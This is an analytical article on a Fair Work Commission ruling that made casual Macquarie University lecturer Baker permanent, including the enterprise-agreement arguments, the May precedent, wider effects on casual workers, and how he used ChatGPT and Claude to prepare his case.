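Crawford found that Baker was not a casual, but he still had to address the university's second defence. LSJ reports that the university argued an order in Baker's favour would be inconsistent with its enterprise agreement and so beyond the Commission's power. Crawford's main answer was that an agreement cannot take away a right in the National Employment Standards. He also thought the agreement could accommodate Baker.

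### What the agreement provides

Macquarie University's 2023 agreement divides continuing academics into three "job families", each with its own mix of duties.

| Job family | Division of working time | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching and Research | Normally 40% teaching, 40% research, 20% service | Expected |
| Teaching and Leadership | Normally 70% teaching, 30% leadership; teaching can rise to 80% by agreement | Not required |
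| Technical/Industry/Commercial | No default, but at least 40% on either teaching or research | Depends on the role |

The university must keep at least 75 per cent of its continuing academic staff, measured in full-time equivalents, in the Teaching and Research family.

The university relied on a research requirement that applies to most continuing academics at Macquarie but not all, since the agreement has "no requirement to undertake research" for the Teaching and Leadership family. A better argument for the university is that none of the three families consists only of teaching. Even a Teaching and Leadership academic who agrees to the maximum teaching load spends a fifth of the job on other work, such as running academic programs. The Technical/Industry/Commercial family combines teaching or research with activities outside traditional academic work. Baker lectured in a computing subject,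 and no family exactly describes that job.

Other clauses in the same agreement weaken this argument. The university promised not to use casuals for work that continuing or fixed-term staff could reasonably do, except to cover fluctuations in its academic and business cycle. It also agreed to create at least 70 academic positions between 2024 and 2026 to reduce casual employment. At least 20 had to be Teaching and Research positions, so the university could put the other 50 in job families where research is optional. The university and the union that negotiated the agreement therefore expected some casuals to move into permanent jobs without a research component. However, the university was to fill all 70 positions by competitive selection, so Baker could apply for one but had no right to be appointed.

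### Why an agreement cannot reduce a minimum right

Under section 55 of the Act, an enterprise agreement must not exclude the National Employment Standards or any part of them. Under section 56, a term has no effect to the extent that it breaks this rule. Section 61 describes the Standards as minimum standards that "cannot be displaced".

An agreement can still add to the Standards, for example by giving employees six weeks of annual leave instead of four, or by letting them take twice as much leave at half pay. But it cannot require more notice of unpaid parental leave than the Act does, because that would leave employees worse off.

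Under Macquarie's agreement, a casual "will not have any expectation of continuing employment". If a clause like that could override the Act, any employer could close the pathway by including one in its agreement.

The university's argument about job families was less direct. Its agreement did not forbid Baker to give a notification, and the university could argue that he had used the pathway and been unsuccessful. Crawford needed a reason to apply the rule to such an indirect obstacle, and a Full Bench had given one ten months earlier.

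### Paper Australia v May

The Fair Work Commission's *Paper Australia Pty Ltd trading as Opal Australian Paper v Anthony May* (2025) concerned a father who needed to leave work early on Thursdays to collect his three children from school, because his wife worked at a hospital clinic until 5:30 pm. May had joined Opal as an apprentice boilermaker in 1985 and now led a team at its Maryvale mill in Victoria. From 2011 the company let him rearrange his Thursday hours.

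In July 2024 the company ended such individual arrangements because an audit had found that they might not comply with its enterprise agreement. The agreement set a roster with a ten-hour day every Thursday, and changing the roster required the consent of the parties to the agreement, including the unions. May then made a formal request under the flexible-work provisions of the National Employment Standards to work from 6:30 am to 3:00 pm on Thursdays instead of 7:00 am to 5:30 pm, and to make up the time on another day.

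Under those provisions, an employer can refuse a parent's request only on "reasonable business grounds". Paper Australia's only ground was the agreement. It did not claim that May's hours would be expensive or disruptive, which would have been hard to believe after 13 years. It argued that the Act gave May a right to ask for different hours, that the roster clause did not stop him from asking, and that avoiding a penalty for breaching the agreement was a reasonable business ground for refusing. The Australian Industry Group, an employer association, supported the company. A single commissioner ordered the company to grant the request, and the company appealed.

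The Full Bench dismissed the appeal on 1 October 2025. Its three members thought the company had assumed what it needed to prove, because granting May's request would breach the agreement only if the roster clause validly applied to the request. They held that May had a right not only to ask, but also not to be refused without reasonable business grounds. A roster clause that was by itself a ground for refusal would reduce that right. The clause therefore had no effect on May's request, and the company could grant it without breaching the agreement.

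The members rejected the company's other argument for the same reason. The flexible-work provisions also bar the Commission from making an order inconsistent with an enterprise agreement. The members held that an order can be inconsistent only with a term that "has operative effect" in the circumstances, and the roster clause had no such effect on May's request.

They limited the ruling. The roster still bound everyone else at the mill. A roster may reflect real operational needs, and an employer can rely on the cost or disruption of departing from it. The ban on inconsistent orders would still prevent the Commission from changing, for example, the penalty rates an agreement sets for particular hours.

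The Commission soon relied on the decision in a case involving another employer, the bank Westpac. According to *Workplace Observer Issue 3* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Carter Newell, Westpac argued that an employee's flexible-work request conflicted with its enterprise agreement. Deputy President Roberts rejected the argument and cited the ruling in May's case.

### How close is the analogy?

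In paragraph 37 of the Baker decision, which Lander & Rogers quote, Crawford called the university's position "analogous to that assessed by the Full Bench" in May's case. Applied to Baker, the Full Bench's reasoning is that the Act allows an employer to refuse a notification only on certain grounds. If a university could also refuse because its agreement had no teaching-only job, the agreement would add a ground and so reduce the employee's right. To that extent the agreement has no effect, and an order making Baker permanent is not inconsistent with it.

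The analogy is close. Both rights belong to the National Employment Standards. Under both, the employer has 21 days to reply and can refuse only on limited grounds, and the Commission can arbitrate disputes. The two bans on inconsistent orders are also worded almost identically. If an ineffective roster clause does not trigger the ban in a dispute about Thursday afternoons, it is hard to see why an ineffective classification clause would trigger it in a dispute about casual status.

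But the grounds for refusal differ in a way that favours the university. In May's case, the Full Bench observed that the Act's examples of reasonable business grounds all concerned practical consequences for the business. None mentioned conflict with an enterprise agreement. The pathway's operational grounds do mention such conflict, and the Act's text on the Fair Work Commission's website refers specifically to terms that would apply to the employee once permanent. Parliament therefore gave enterprise agreements a role in the pathway that they do not have in the flexible-work provisions.

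The university could appeal on this point. A requirement to do research is a term that would apply to Baker only once he was permanent, and taking on research would be a substantial change for someone hired to lecture. If every term that makes conversion difficult has no effect, an employer would never have such a term to comply with, so this ground for refusal would never apply.

The best reply is that setting the conditions of a permanent job is different from ruling that job out. The ground for refusal depends on how much the employee's conditions would have to change, so it presupposes a permanent job to change to. An employer cannot use it to refuse merely because no classification fits. On this reading, the ruling in May's case answers the university's claim that it had no classification for Baker. It answers less fully the claim that Baker would have to become a researcher, which the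 Commission has to consider when it decides whether an order would be fair.

### Whether an order was fair and reasonable

Crawford could have accepted everything Baker said about the National Employment Standards and still declined to make an order, if the changes needed to comply with the agreement would have made the order unfair or unreasonable.

This is where the detail of the job families matters. According to Future Campus, Crawford suggested that the agreement's classifications were flexible enough for Baker to be a continuing member of staff. The report does not name the family he had in mind, but two are plausible:

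- **Teaching and Leadership** is the obvious choice, since it has no research requirement. If Baker agreed to spend 80 per cent of his time on teaching, the rest would come to 36 hours a year on the hours reported for him.
- **Technical/Industry/Commercial** has no default workload and is meant as a bridge between industry and academia. That could suit a computing lecturer who also works on applying AI in different sectors.

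Neither would require much change to Baker's existing work. The rule that 75 per cent of continuing staff must belong to the Teaching and Research family would not have been much of an obstacle, because his job is only about a ninth of a full-time one.

Crawford's view of the classifications also gives the order a second basis. If the agreement could accommodate Baker, the order did not conflict with it, even if Crawford was wrong to rely on May's case. The university would then have to overcome both points on appeal. But Crawford only suggested that the classifications are flexible, which is weaker than finding that Baker belonged in a particular one. Lander & Rogers put more weight on the first basis, and read the decision as meaning that the lack of a suitable classification is not, by itself, a reason to refuse.

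In a later case, the Commission treated these questions separately. A painting and decorating teacher at TAFE, a public provider of vocational training, had averaged between five and six hours a week in 2023 and 2024 and about 12 in 2025. FairWorkMate reports that the Commission found he was not a casual and provisionally considered it fair and reasonable to make him part-time, at an average of ten hours a week. The Commission still wanted more information about compliance with the enterprise agreement.

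### The order and the 180 hours

Baker was entitled to a permanent part-time role with minimum hours averaged over a year, according to The Lawyer Mag. Future Campus reports that the university will employ him for 180 hours, allocated over the year, based on his existing workload.

Spread over 52 weeks, 180 hours is about 3.5 hours a week. But Baker's teaching falls in two 13-week semesters, so it comes to about seven hours a week during semesters and none between semesters. Averaging the hours over a year lets a permanent job follow the academic calendar. The agreement already does this for full-time academics, whose workload must fit within a 35-hour week averaged over the year.

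Future Campus does not say which tasks the 180 hours include. For continuing staff, the agreement's workload rules count preparation, marking and student consultation as well as class time. If the 180 hours cover all of these, seven hours a week might mean a two-hour lecture and five hours of other work, but if they cover only class time, Baker's workload is considerably larger. The agreement sets a full-time year at 1,575 working hours, so 180 hours of total working time would be about 11 per cent of a full-time job.

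The order would change Baker's conditions under the agreement in several ways:

| | Casual | Continuing part-time |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Hourly rate that includes a 25% loading | Share of a full-time salary, without the loading |
| Paid annual leave | None | Four weeks a year, at part-time hours |
| Employer superannuation (retirement savings) | The legal minimum | 17% of ordinary earnings |
| How the job ends | One hour's notice | No end date; ends by resignation, redundancy or another process in the agreement |

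Baker is probably worse off financially in an ordinary year as a permanent employee than as a casual. The Ombudsman's illustrative rates, which are not academic rates, were $50 an hour for a casual and $40 for a permanent employee. At those rates, 180 hours would earn a casual $9,000 and a permanent employee $7,200. Four weeks of annual leave at 3.5 hours a week would add about $560, if the university pays it on top of the 180 hours. The higher superannuation contribution would close only part of the remaining gap. Baker's actual result depends on the salary level the university gives him, because it pays casual academics by type of activity and continuing staff by grade.

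In return, he mostly gets security. He has a claim to 180 hours of work each year, and if the university no longer needs the teaching, it has to follow a redundancy process. The agreement allows probation in a first continuing job, normally for up to two years. Neither report mentions whether Baker will be on probation. Even on probation, a continuing academic dismissed for poor performance gets at least two months' notice.

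He also gives up the freedom to decline next semester's teaching and take other work, since a permanent employee would have to resign or ask for leave to do that. Conversion does not entitle him to more hours, so the order gives him a secure job that does not pay enough to live on.

Continuing staff in all three families have access to promotion and the university's study leave program. Baker first became interested in a part-time role because it would let him apply for research grants. He may value that chance, along with promotion and study leave, more than other types of leave or superannuation.

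## What does the ruling change for universities and other casual staff?

Crawford's order applies only to Baker and Macquarie University. Another casual lecturer who wants a permanent job still has to go through the pathway separately. McNamara reports that Baker told the Australian Financial Review he wanted the win to set a precedent for the "permanent casual system" in universities.

### How far other Commission members have to follow it

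The Commission does not have the strict rules of precedent that courts have. In practice, a single member follows a Full Bench decision unless the facts or the legislation differ enough to justify another result. A decision by one commissioner has less authority. Other members will take it seriously, particularly while there are so few decisions on the pathway, but they can disagree with it and explain why.

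Crawford's ruling on the enterprise agreement is harder for universities to avoid than his finding that Baker was not a casual, because it applied the Full Bench's decision in May's flexible-work case. A university that repeated Macquarie's argument would have to explain why the Full Bench's reasoning does not extend to casual status. The finding about Baker does not rest on a Full Bench decision, and it depends on one lecturer's record in a core subject. Another commissioner could agree with Crawford about the law and still find that a different lecturer was a casual. Lander & Rogers accordingly advised universities that they do not have to convert every casual academic who mainly teaches.

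### Did the university appeal?

Under section 604 of the Act, a party that loses before a single member can appeal to a Full Bench only with the Full Bench's permission. The Full Bench must give permission if it thinks an appeal would be in the public interest, and there is a good argument that this one would be, because the decision is the first on a new national right. The university would then have to show that Crawford had made an error, such as misreading the Act. If it succeeded, the Full Bench could change the decision, replace it or send the case back to a single member.

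Two appeals from 2026 show how results can vary. A Gold Coast plastic surgery business argued that it had not dismissed its marketing manager, because it had offered her casual work after making her redundant. The Full Bench refused permission to appeal in March, so the original decision stood, according to *Casual role offer doesn't cancel out dismissal* in HRD, a magazine for human resources managers. In a dispute about a stevedoring award, the Full Bench found the deputy president's reasoning flawed but sent the case back instead of settling the underlying question itself (FairWorkMate, 2026).

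The ordinary time limit for an appeal is 21 days, which in Baker's case ended on 2 September 2026. Lander & Rogers wrote that day that an appeal "remains possible". No appeal had been reported by early December. The university may have appealed without press coverage, and the Full Bench can accept a late appeal, but as far as is publicly known, Crawford's decision stands.

The university has a practical reason not to appeal. The order commits it to 180 hours a year of teaching that it needs anyway. If it lost before a Full Bench, Commission members sitting alone would probably follow that ruling in claims by its other casuals and against any other university.

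### The next decisions

The next known decision on the pathway, [2026] FWC 3338, also favoured the employee, the painting and decorating teacher at TAFE. He had started in April 2022 and worked at several campuses. The Commission found that he was not a casual when he notified TAFE on 14 December 2025.

FairWorkMate puts his average weekly hours at 5.65 in 2023, 5.83 in 2024 and 12.14 in 2025, so the finding suggests that a large change in hours need not defeat a claim. The provisional order of ten hours a week is above his three-year average of about 7.9 but below his 2025 average. The Commission does not seem to have simply adopted his latest workload, and an employee whose hours have recently risen cannot count on keeping all of them. No final order was public by early December 2026, so the figure may have changed after the Commission received the information it wanted about TAFE's enterprise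 agreement.

No employee is known to have lost a pathway decision. But there are only two decisions, both about teachers at public institutions that run the same courses every year, so they are a poor guide to the next applicant's chances. Many disputes also never reach a published decision, because conciliation is confidential and people with weak claims may settle or give up at that stage.

FairWorkMate's *Adam Hughes Henry v University of Canberra* (2026) describes another university case from about the same time but gives no outcome. The dispute was about the university's enterprise agreement and the National Employment Standards. The Standards cover many subjects besides casual employment, so the description does not show whether Henry used the pathway.

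HRD's *Fair Work Commission rules OSM should have made steward permanent* describes a ship's steward who won permanent status in late August 2026 by a different route, his enterprise agreement. He had worked since early 2020 for OSM, a labour-hire company that crews offshore oil and gas vessels. The agreement required OSM to convert a casual who had worked three consecutive swings (rostered periods at sea) within a year, unless conversion would cause redundancies in the next 12 months. OSM refused because its clients had not guaranteed future work. The Commission found this reason too general, since OSM's own rosters showed stewards working until January 2026.

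OSM also argued that the clause conflicted with the Act, which gives employers more room to refuse. The Commission rejected this because an agreement can be more generous than the Act without being inconsistent with it. This is consistent with Baker's case, where Macquarie could not rely on an agreement that gave Baker less than the legal minimum. The steward also did better on timing, because the Commission held that OSM should have converted him from the pay cycle after his request in October 2024, whereas an order under the pathway applies only to the future.

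### Who gains and who objects

The clearest beneficiaries are people who teach the same subject every year and do not want a full academic career. Future Campus points to casual teachers of information technology, many of whom might value a small permanent job alongside other work. Gwilym Croucher and Liz Baré estimate that casuals do 27 per cent of IT teaching, but this does not show how many people could convert, because some of those hours belong to people who taught for one semester or who prefer the casual loading.

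Casual academics also do many jobs other than lecturing. Croucher and Baré found that casuals account for less than a third of teaching hours and spend only a quarter of their time on lecturing or marking, according to Future Campus' *Numbers Recalibrate Casual Crisis*. Crawford relied heavily on how students would be disrupted if the lecturer in a core subject did not turn up. A tutor who takes one of twelve classes in that subject is easier to replace, and a laboratory demonstrator may be easier still. Tutors and demonstrators could still rely on their regular hours and the university's continuing need for the work, but they would have weaker evidence that they could not refuse shifts.

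Future Campus predicts that university managers will welcome the ruling. Almost all of them want more permanent staff who only teach, because a lecturer without research time can take more classes. Future Campus describes these continuing jobs as more expensive than casual ones. This is not obvious in an ordinary year, since a casual who becomes permanent, like Baker, loses the 25 per cent loading. The extra cost is likely to come when enrolments fall and the university has to pay for a redundancy instead of not offering another contract.

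The ruling also creates administrative difficulties for managers. Lander & Rogers recommended that universities entering negotiations over new enterprise agreements check whether those agreements allow teaching positions at a very small fraction of full-time, and whether their workload rules can handle work that stops between semesters. The firm thought these questions would matter even if a Full Bench overturned the decision. LSJ's *A permanent change* predicts that employers will find it difficult to reconcile the pathway with limits in their agreements.

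The NTEU has more mixed interests, because it has campaigned against casual employment but also defends the convention that academics spend 40 per cent of their time on teaching, 40 per cent on research and 20 per cent on service. A permanent lecturing-only job breaks with that convention. The publication Future Campus predicts that the judgment will displease the union for this reason, and reports that the union is already resisting more teaching-intensive jobs at the University of Sydney.

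A separate dispute at the University of Melbourne suggests how strongly the union protects research time. The agreement there reserves at least 20 per cent of an academic's workload for research, keeping up with the field and professional practice. The union argued that academics could choose to spend all of that time on research, while the university said they always needed a supervisor's agreement, according to FairWorkMate's *National Tertiary Education Industry Union-Victorian Division (283V-VICD) v The University of Melbourne* (2026).

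A few conversions like Baker's would have little effect on the 40/40/20 model. At 180 hours each, almost nine would make up one full-time position. The union has more reason to worry about the next round of bargaining, when universities can cite the ruling in asking for a permanent teaching-only classification. They could then advertise full-time jobs under that classification, including jobs that would otherwise have come with research time.

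### Could universities simply keep hiring new casuals?

Six weeks after the decision, Baker himself warned in Times Higher Education's *Casual conversion ruling puts universities in a quandary* (2026) that universities could end up having to constantly employ more casuals to meet their teaching needs.

A casual lecturer who starts teaching at the end of February reaches the six months' service needed to bring a claim at the end of August, during the second semester, if the employment continues through the mid-year break. A university that wanted to be certain of avoiding claims would have to replace its casual lecturers every semester. It could probably risk keeping them longer, because a lecturer with only two semesters' teaching would find it hard to prove that both sides expected the work to continue indefinitely. By the third year, however, the lecturer would have a record like Baker's.

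Some foreign evidence suggests that employers behave this way. In South Korea, temporary and agency workers gained additional rights after twelve months. Employers often dismissed them after eleven, or swapped them with other employers, according to *Submission to the Closing Loopholes Review* (Peetz, 2026). David Peetz, an emeritus professor at the Centre for Future Work, a progressive research institute, also thinks that some Australian casuals will not ask for permanent status because they fear damaging their relationship with the employer or losing the job.

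The Act bans changing or ending a casual's job to avoid the pathway, which makes the tactic risky. The protection is easiest to use when a university drops someone straight after a notification, and harder when it never gives a lecturer a third semester and says that it wanted a specialist or had a doctoral student to support. If the university replaced its casuals, it would also have to find and train a new lecturer for each core subject, and students would get someone teaching it for the first time.

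### How many casuals there are, and how many have converted

Casual employment in universities was falling before Baker's case. The figures below, in full-time equivalents, come from the Department of Education's *2025 Staff Data* and cover all university staff, including those who do not teach.

| Year | Casual staff | All staff | Casual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 24,350 | 137,055 | 17.8% |
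| 2023 | 19,603 | 136,212 | 14.4% |
| 2024 | 20,016 | 142,606 | 14.0% |
| 2025 (casual figure estimated) | 19,402 | 145,882 | 13.3% |

The largest fall came in 2020, when the pandemic began and universities lost more than 4,000 full-time equivalent casual positions. Casual numbers then barely moved until 2025, the first full year of the pathway, when they fell by about 600. Permanent and fixed-term staff working part-time increased by about 1,200 in the same year. Some of the additional staff may be former casuals, but the figures do not show where they came from, and universities were also hiring more full-time staff. Times Higher Education's *Staff numbers up, casualisation down at Australian universities* (2026) noted that the decline began before the new law and called the sector's response to the law ad hoc.

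Nobody seems to know how many people have used the pathway. In 2024 the Australian Bureau of Statistics asked casuals whether they had discussed conversion with their employer and what had happened, but it did not ask permanent employees, so it missed almost everyone who had converted. As Peetz points out, it could find only those converts who had since gone back to casual work, presumably in another job.

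Peetz instead looked at the share of all Australian employees without paid leave, using 46 quarters of data from 2014 to 2025. After allowing for the long-term trend, the pandemic and the 2021 law, Peetz found the share was about 1.2 percentage points lower after the 2024 reform. That is roughly one casual in twenty. By comparison, 27 per cent of casuals say they would rather not be casual.

The effect was strongest among full-time workers, at about 1.5 points. Among part-time workers, who include most people in Baker's position, it was about half as large and could have been due to chance. The analysis covers only four quarters after the reform. New rules on labour-hire workers' pay also took effect around that time, and Peetz accepts that their effect on full-time casuals is hard to separate from the pathway's. The analysis dates from March 2026, so it cannot show whether Baker's win has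 encouraged more people to apply.

Employers and the union also disagree about how many long-term casuals there are to convert. In Times Higher Education's *‘Treadmill’ casual academic image ‘a myth’, bosses claim*, employer representative Laughton described most casual academics as short-term staff with few hours, typically doctoral students or people from industry who give an occasional class. The union's Barnes accused the employers of cherry-picking the five universities behind that claim and called for a single public source of data. If Laughton is right, most casual academics have no case like Baker's. The dispute matters less to someone who has taught the same subject for three years, because the Commission considers each person's job individually.

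### Workers outside universities

The pathway covers casuals in every industry under the national system, and many of them have better evidence than Baker had. His weakest point was the gap between semesters, a problem that casuals who work the same shifts all year don't have.

Samuel Andriessen, a field technician in South Australia, worked nearly every weekday for two years, including 99 of 101 Mondays. HRD's *Fair Work clears unfair dismissal claim* reports that in May 2026 the Commission allowed him to pursue an unfair dismissal claim despite his casual contract. To bring such a claim, a casual needs regular work and a reasonable expectation that it will continue. Meeting that test did not make Andriessen permanent. But if he had used the pathway to permanent employment while he still had the job, his timesheets would have been strong evidence of a regular pattern, and his employer would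 have struggled to argue that it chose each week whether to offer him work.

Others in a similar position include vocational teachers, school staff with set hours each term, and labour-hire workers on long rosters. They would still need to show more than regular work. HRD's *Casual worker said he was fired; Fair Work Commission disagreed* draws the same point from the failed dismissal claim of a casual whose employer told him in August 2025 that there was no work.

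People who fill in for absent staff are in a much weaker position. One school worker took 19 engagements in almost a year from an emergency list, with long and uneven gaps between them. The Commission accepted that she honestly expected 2026 to be like 2025 but found no regular pattern, according to HRD's *Fair Work dismisses casual's unfair dismissal claim over irregular shifts*. That was also an unfair dismissal case, but she would have had the same difficulty under the pathway, because it requires a mutual expectation of continuing work. For fruit pickers hired for one harvest and staff at a summer bar, the employer may also have no work once the season ends.

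Construction falls in between, because a builder may need carpenters every year but have no work for a particular carpenter when a project finishes. Master Builders ACT told its members to judge casual status on the current reality of the job, and warned that neither company policies nor enterprise agreements would override an eligible employee's entitlement. Its advice did not mention that an employer can still refuse on fair and reasonable operational grounds. A builder with no further projects under contract would have a much stronger case for refusing than a university that teaches the same computing subject every year.

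## How did Baker use AI, and how much did it contribute to the result?

Baker gives AI most of the credit for his win. By his account, it suggested the claim, did the legal research, checked its own references and answered the university's arguments. Several lawyers and academics who commented on the case give more credit to his computing skill or to its facts. There is fairly good evidence that AI led him to bring the case, but much weaker evidence that it affected the outcome after that.

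### How Baker prepared the case

Almost everything publicly known about Baker's method comes from his own account, given in an interview with Information Age and in remarks to the Australian Financial Review that The Lawyer Mag reported. He mainly used ChatGPT Pro, which costs him US$200 (about A$280) a month. He also used Claude, a competing system made by Anthropic.

In October 2025, ChatGPT suggested a part-time job, told Baker to go ahead and gave him arguments, but it "didn't actually mention that nobody had successfully run a case" under the new law.

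Baker then gave the AI tools his case material, including emails and records of conversations and meetings. A chatbot needs such records to apply the Fair Work Act's rules on casual employment to a particular case. According to McNamara, Baker told the Australian Financial Review that his premium subscription let him upload everything and verify all the work. He thought many of the poor AI-assisted claims reaching the Commission came from free or less powerful tools.

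Anyone copying this step now would have to leave some material out. In guidance issued on 24 August 2026, twelve days after the decision, the Commission told parties not to enter other people's personal information into public AI tools. Clayton Utz's *Mopping up AI Slop* notes that the ban also covers settlement discussions and documents obtained under Commission orders. Silvapulle and colleagues, who write for employers, warn that employees who upload their employer's confidential documents may breach a contract or an IT policy and be disciplined. They add that an employer who disciplines an employee during a dispute may be accused of doing so because the employee complained.

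To research the case, Baker set up AI agents that read "hundreds of Fair Work rulings". No earlier decisions dealt with the pathway, so the agents searched for rulings on other parts of the Act that raised a similar problem.

Baker said he had trained the agents "to chase down every citation", and that they checked everything he said each day while he worked on the case. By "trained" he presumably meant giving them standing instructions, since a ChatGPT subscriber does not retrain the underlying model. He also told Information Age that fabricated citations had become much rarer and that a user could "make sure you've got the rules in place" to deal with them.

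This kind of check works well for catching cases that do not exist, provided the agent searches for the ruling rather than relying on its memory. It is less reliable when the case is real but does not support the argument, because the agent then has to understand both the ruling and the argument.

The agents also anticipated the university's arguments. When the university filed a late submission on the eve of the hearing, Baker told ChatGPT and Claude to work through how the case might unfold. They found the relevant rulings and prepared a response, and he doubted he had spent even two hours on it. Without AI, he would have had to read the submission, look up the cases and work out an answer himself in one evening, which a busy lawyer might also have struggled to do.

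Baker did a good deal himself. He chose to bring the case, partly because he objected to the university sector's reliance on long-term casuals and partly "for the lulz" (for fun). He gathered the records, set up the agents and directed them. He represented himself, so he was responsible for whatever he filed, and he appeared against an experienced barrister at the hearing on 12 May. His remarks in Information Age and The Lawyer Mag do not describe the hearing, so it is unclear how much he spoke, whether the barrister cross-examined him and whether he consulted AI while it was under way.

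### What the public record leaves out

The published accounts include none of Baker's prompts or drafts. They also do not cover how often the agents made mistakes, how many of those mistakes Baker caught himself, or how the work was divided between ChatGPT and Claude. An agent that was almost always right would deserve more credit than one Baker often had to correct, but both could have produced the same final submission.

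The two publications also differ on when the AI became good at the work. Baker told Information Age that it was taking apart the university's arguments very skilfully "by late last year", meaning late 2025. The Lawyer Mag reported that ChatGPT Pro struggled with legal questions at first and needed a lot of help, but that newer versions were handling arguments and raising key concerns "by June".

June doesn't fit the timeline well. June 2025 was four months before ChatGPT suggested the claim, and June 2026 was after the hearing. Baker may have been describing the technology in general, or work he did while waiting for the decision. The date matters because if the AI was already capable in late 2025, it could have shaped the notification and the application. If it became capable only in mid-2026, Baker must have done much of the early legal thinking himself.

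It is also unclear whether Crawford's decision mentions AI. Silvapulle and colleagues report that Baker told the Commission he had used ChatGPT extensively, so Crawford and the university knew. But the passages that McNamara, Future Campus and Lander & Rogers quote from the decision are all about Baker's employment and the law, and FairWorkMate's short summary does not mention AI. Crawford is not known to have praised or criticised the AI's work.

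### Who gets the credit

Baker sees his case as an early example of what most people will be able to do. He told the Australian Financial Review that by August 2031 everybody would have an AI agent as capable as his, as a standard feature of a desktop computer. He argued that AI would give individuals something similar to the lawyers who already answer very wealthy people quickly. He also said that the decision in his case would change the distribution of power "between labour and capital". However, he told Information Age that self-represented people who use ChatGPT badly are expensive for the Commission, and that he did not know the solution.

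Rachel Drew, an employment partner at the law firm Thomsons, took nearly the opposite lesson from the case. She told McNamara that it was not "automation of lawyering" but "augmentation of expertise", and that AI could produce excellent legal results "only in expert hands". Madeleine Porter (2026) took a similar view in *The rise of the AI-driven modern lawyer*, an opinion article for the magazine Lawyers Weekly. She argued that representing oneself effectively takes legal knowledge, critical judgement and an understanding of court procedure, which a subscription to an AI platform does not supply. Porter called Baker an exception because he could direct AI agents more precisely than most self-represented people could.

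Baker's expertise was in computing, which is a difficulty for both of them. He had no legal training, and McNamara reports that he did not know much workplace law. His win therefore supports the claim that skill with AI matters, but it is evidence against the claim that a person also needs legal knowledge, at least in a case like this one. Drew came close to accepting this when she urged lawyers to become "expert AI users, like Mr Baker".

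In an article that Monash Lens republished from The Conversation, Genevieve Grant agrees that Baker had a rare level of skill, and adds that his dispute was narrow and he brought it to a tribunal designed for people without lawyers. Someone with the same skill might do much worse in a long trial with many witnesses and strict rules of evidence.

Grant is also more optimistic than Drew or Porter about what AI could do for other people. Most Australians earn too much for free legal aid and too little to pay a lawyer. Grant thinks AI tools could help those with a suitable problem and the ability to handle it, but considers such cases "few and far between". Baker and Grant agree that AI can widen access to justice, and disagree mainly about how many people will benefit and how soon.

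Jeannie Paterson, a law professor at the University of Melbourne, said the win showed that people were complacent in assuming that humans are better than AI, but that it did not mean the end of lawyers.

Many of these commentators have a commercial interest in the answer. Drew's firm sells legal services, and so do Lander & Rogers and Clayton Utz, which published the article by Silvapulle and colleagues. Lawyers Weekly lists Porter's article under iManage, a company that sells software to law firms. FairWorkMate charges for an AI adviser on workplace law. Baker works on applying AI in different sectors, and a famous win is good publicity for that work. Grant and Paterson have no obvious product to sell. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but a law firm's claim that people still need lawyers should be judged on the reasons it gives.

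### From finding the claim to arguing it

AI's contribution is clearest at the start. Both publications report that ChatGPT suggested the idea, and Baker said the case "would never have happened" if he had been forbidden to use AI. He could have learned about the pathway from the Fair Work Ombudsman's website, but he was planning his career, not looking for a legal claim.

People who know about a right may still not use it. According to Wolters Kluwer (2026), a legal publisher, AI encourages people to lodge claims by reducing the administrative, cognitive and emotional obstacles that lead some to give up, and by offering them a guide to the procedure and an opinion on their chances.

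The cost of a lawyer makes Baker's statement more believable. HRD's *She skipped the lawyer, used AI, and won her case. Now what?* puts the fees of Australian employment lawyers at $300 to $700 an hour. Eight months of ChatGPT Pro, from the first suggestion in October to the hearing in May, cost about $2,240, which would have bought about three to seven and a half hours of a lawyer's time. Baker was already using the subscription for other things. He would probably not have recovered a lawyer's fees even after winning, and the permanent job may pay him slightly less than the casual one did, so few people in his position would spend thousands of dollars on a lawyer.

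ChatGPT's advice at this stage was incomplete. A careful lawyer would have told Baker that the law was untested, and he might then have decided not to go ahead.

Baker next had to frame his claim, but the evidence of how he did this is poor. Grant infers from the decision that Baker kept his argument to the teaching he had done in one unit. Less expert users of AI often file what Grant calls "kitchen sink" arguments, which mix good points with weak, exaggerated and nonsensical ones. A chatbot can easily keep producing arguments, so somebody has to decide which to leave out. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Baker did this himself, told his agents to, or followed their advice.

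Baker makes his most specific claims about using AI for research. None of the accounts of the case mentions a fabricated citation, and the university's barrister would have had good reason to point one out. It therefore seems that either the agents' checks worked or Baker checked the citations well himself.

Whether the research affected the result depends largely on one ruling, the Full Bench's decision in May's case. Lander & Rogers think the outcome largely followed from that decision once Crawford saw the dispute as a conflict between the National Employment Standards and an enterprise agreement. Somebody searching for rulings on casual lecturers would probably have missed it, because it concerned a mill worker's flexible hours. The Full Bench published it only in October 2025, the month Baker first heard of the pathway, so an AI system relying on its training data might also have missed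 it.

If Baker's agents found May's case, they found the most useful precedent available, the kind of "neat analogy" Baker described. But the published accounts do not identify who raised it. The university's lawyers could have done so, because they would have had to explain why it did not apply. Crawford could also have thought of it without help, since a commissioner would be expected to know a Full Bench decision from the previous year.

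Lander & Rogers report that Baker used AI to draft his submissions, but how much he rewrote is unknown. The submissions were good enough for Crawford to follow the argument and accept it. Baker said the AI "absolutely demolished" the university's arguments and compared the result to a football match that ended 50–nil. Crawford's reasoning was less one-sided than that, since he gave reduced weight to one of the factors in Baker's favour.

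There is no evidence that AI did any of the advocacy at the hearing. It may have helped Baker prepare for questions, as his work on the late submission suggests, but he still had to answer them himself.

### Would Baker have won without AI?

Silvapulle and colleagues write that the outcome "turned on the evidence rather than the AI-generated materials". This is partly right, because Baker could have used his contracts and a timetable to prove most of the facts that Crawford relied on.

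But somebody had to see that the university's need for a lecturer in future years mattered under section 15A, and give Crawford the documents that proved it. The university's second defence was mainly a legal argument about whether an enterprise agreement could stop Baker from becoming permanent, so he could not have rebutted it with three years of timetables.

Even on that point, Baker may not have needed AI. The Commission can do its own research, and Crawford had another reason for rejecting the defence, since he thought the agreement's job classifications were flexible enough to include Baker. A competent lawyer with the same facts would probably also have won. The only other known decision on the pathway, about the TAFE painting teacher, also favoured the employee, which suggests that regular teaching work helps an employee's case a lot under the new law, whoever presents it.

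Because the law was new, nobody had experience of arguing a pathway case, which reduced the advantage of the university's lawyers. An unfair dismissal specialist, by contrast, may have run a hundred similar cases and know what persuades each commissioner. But Baker's agents also had no earlier judgment to copy. They had to work from the wording of the Act and from rulings on other subjects, which is harder than summarising settled law.

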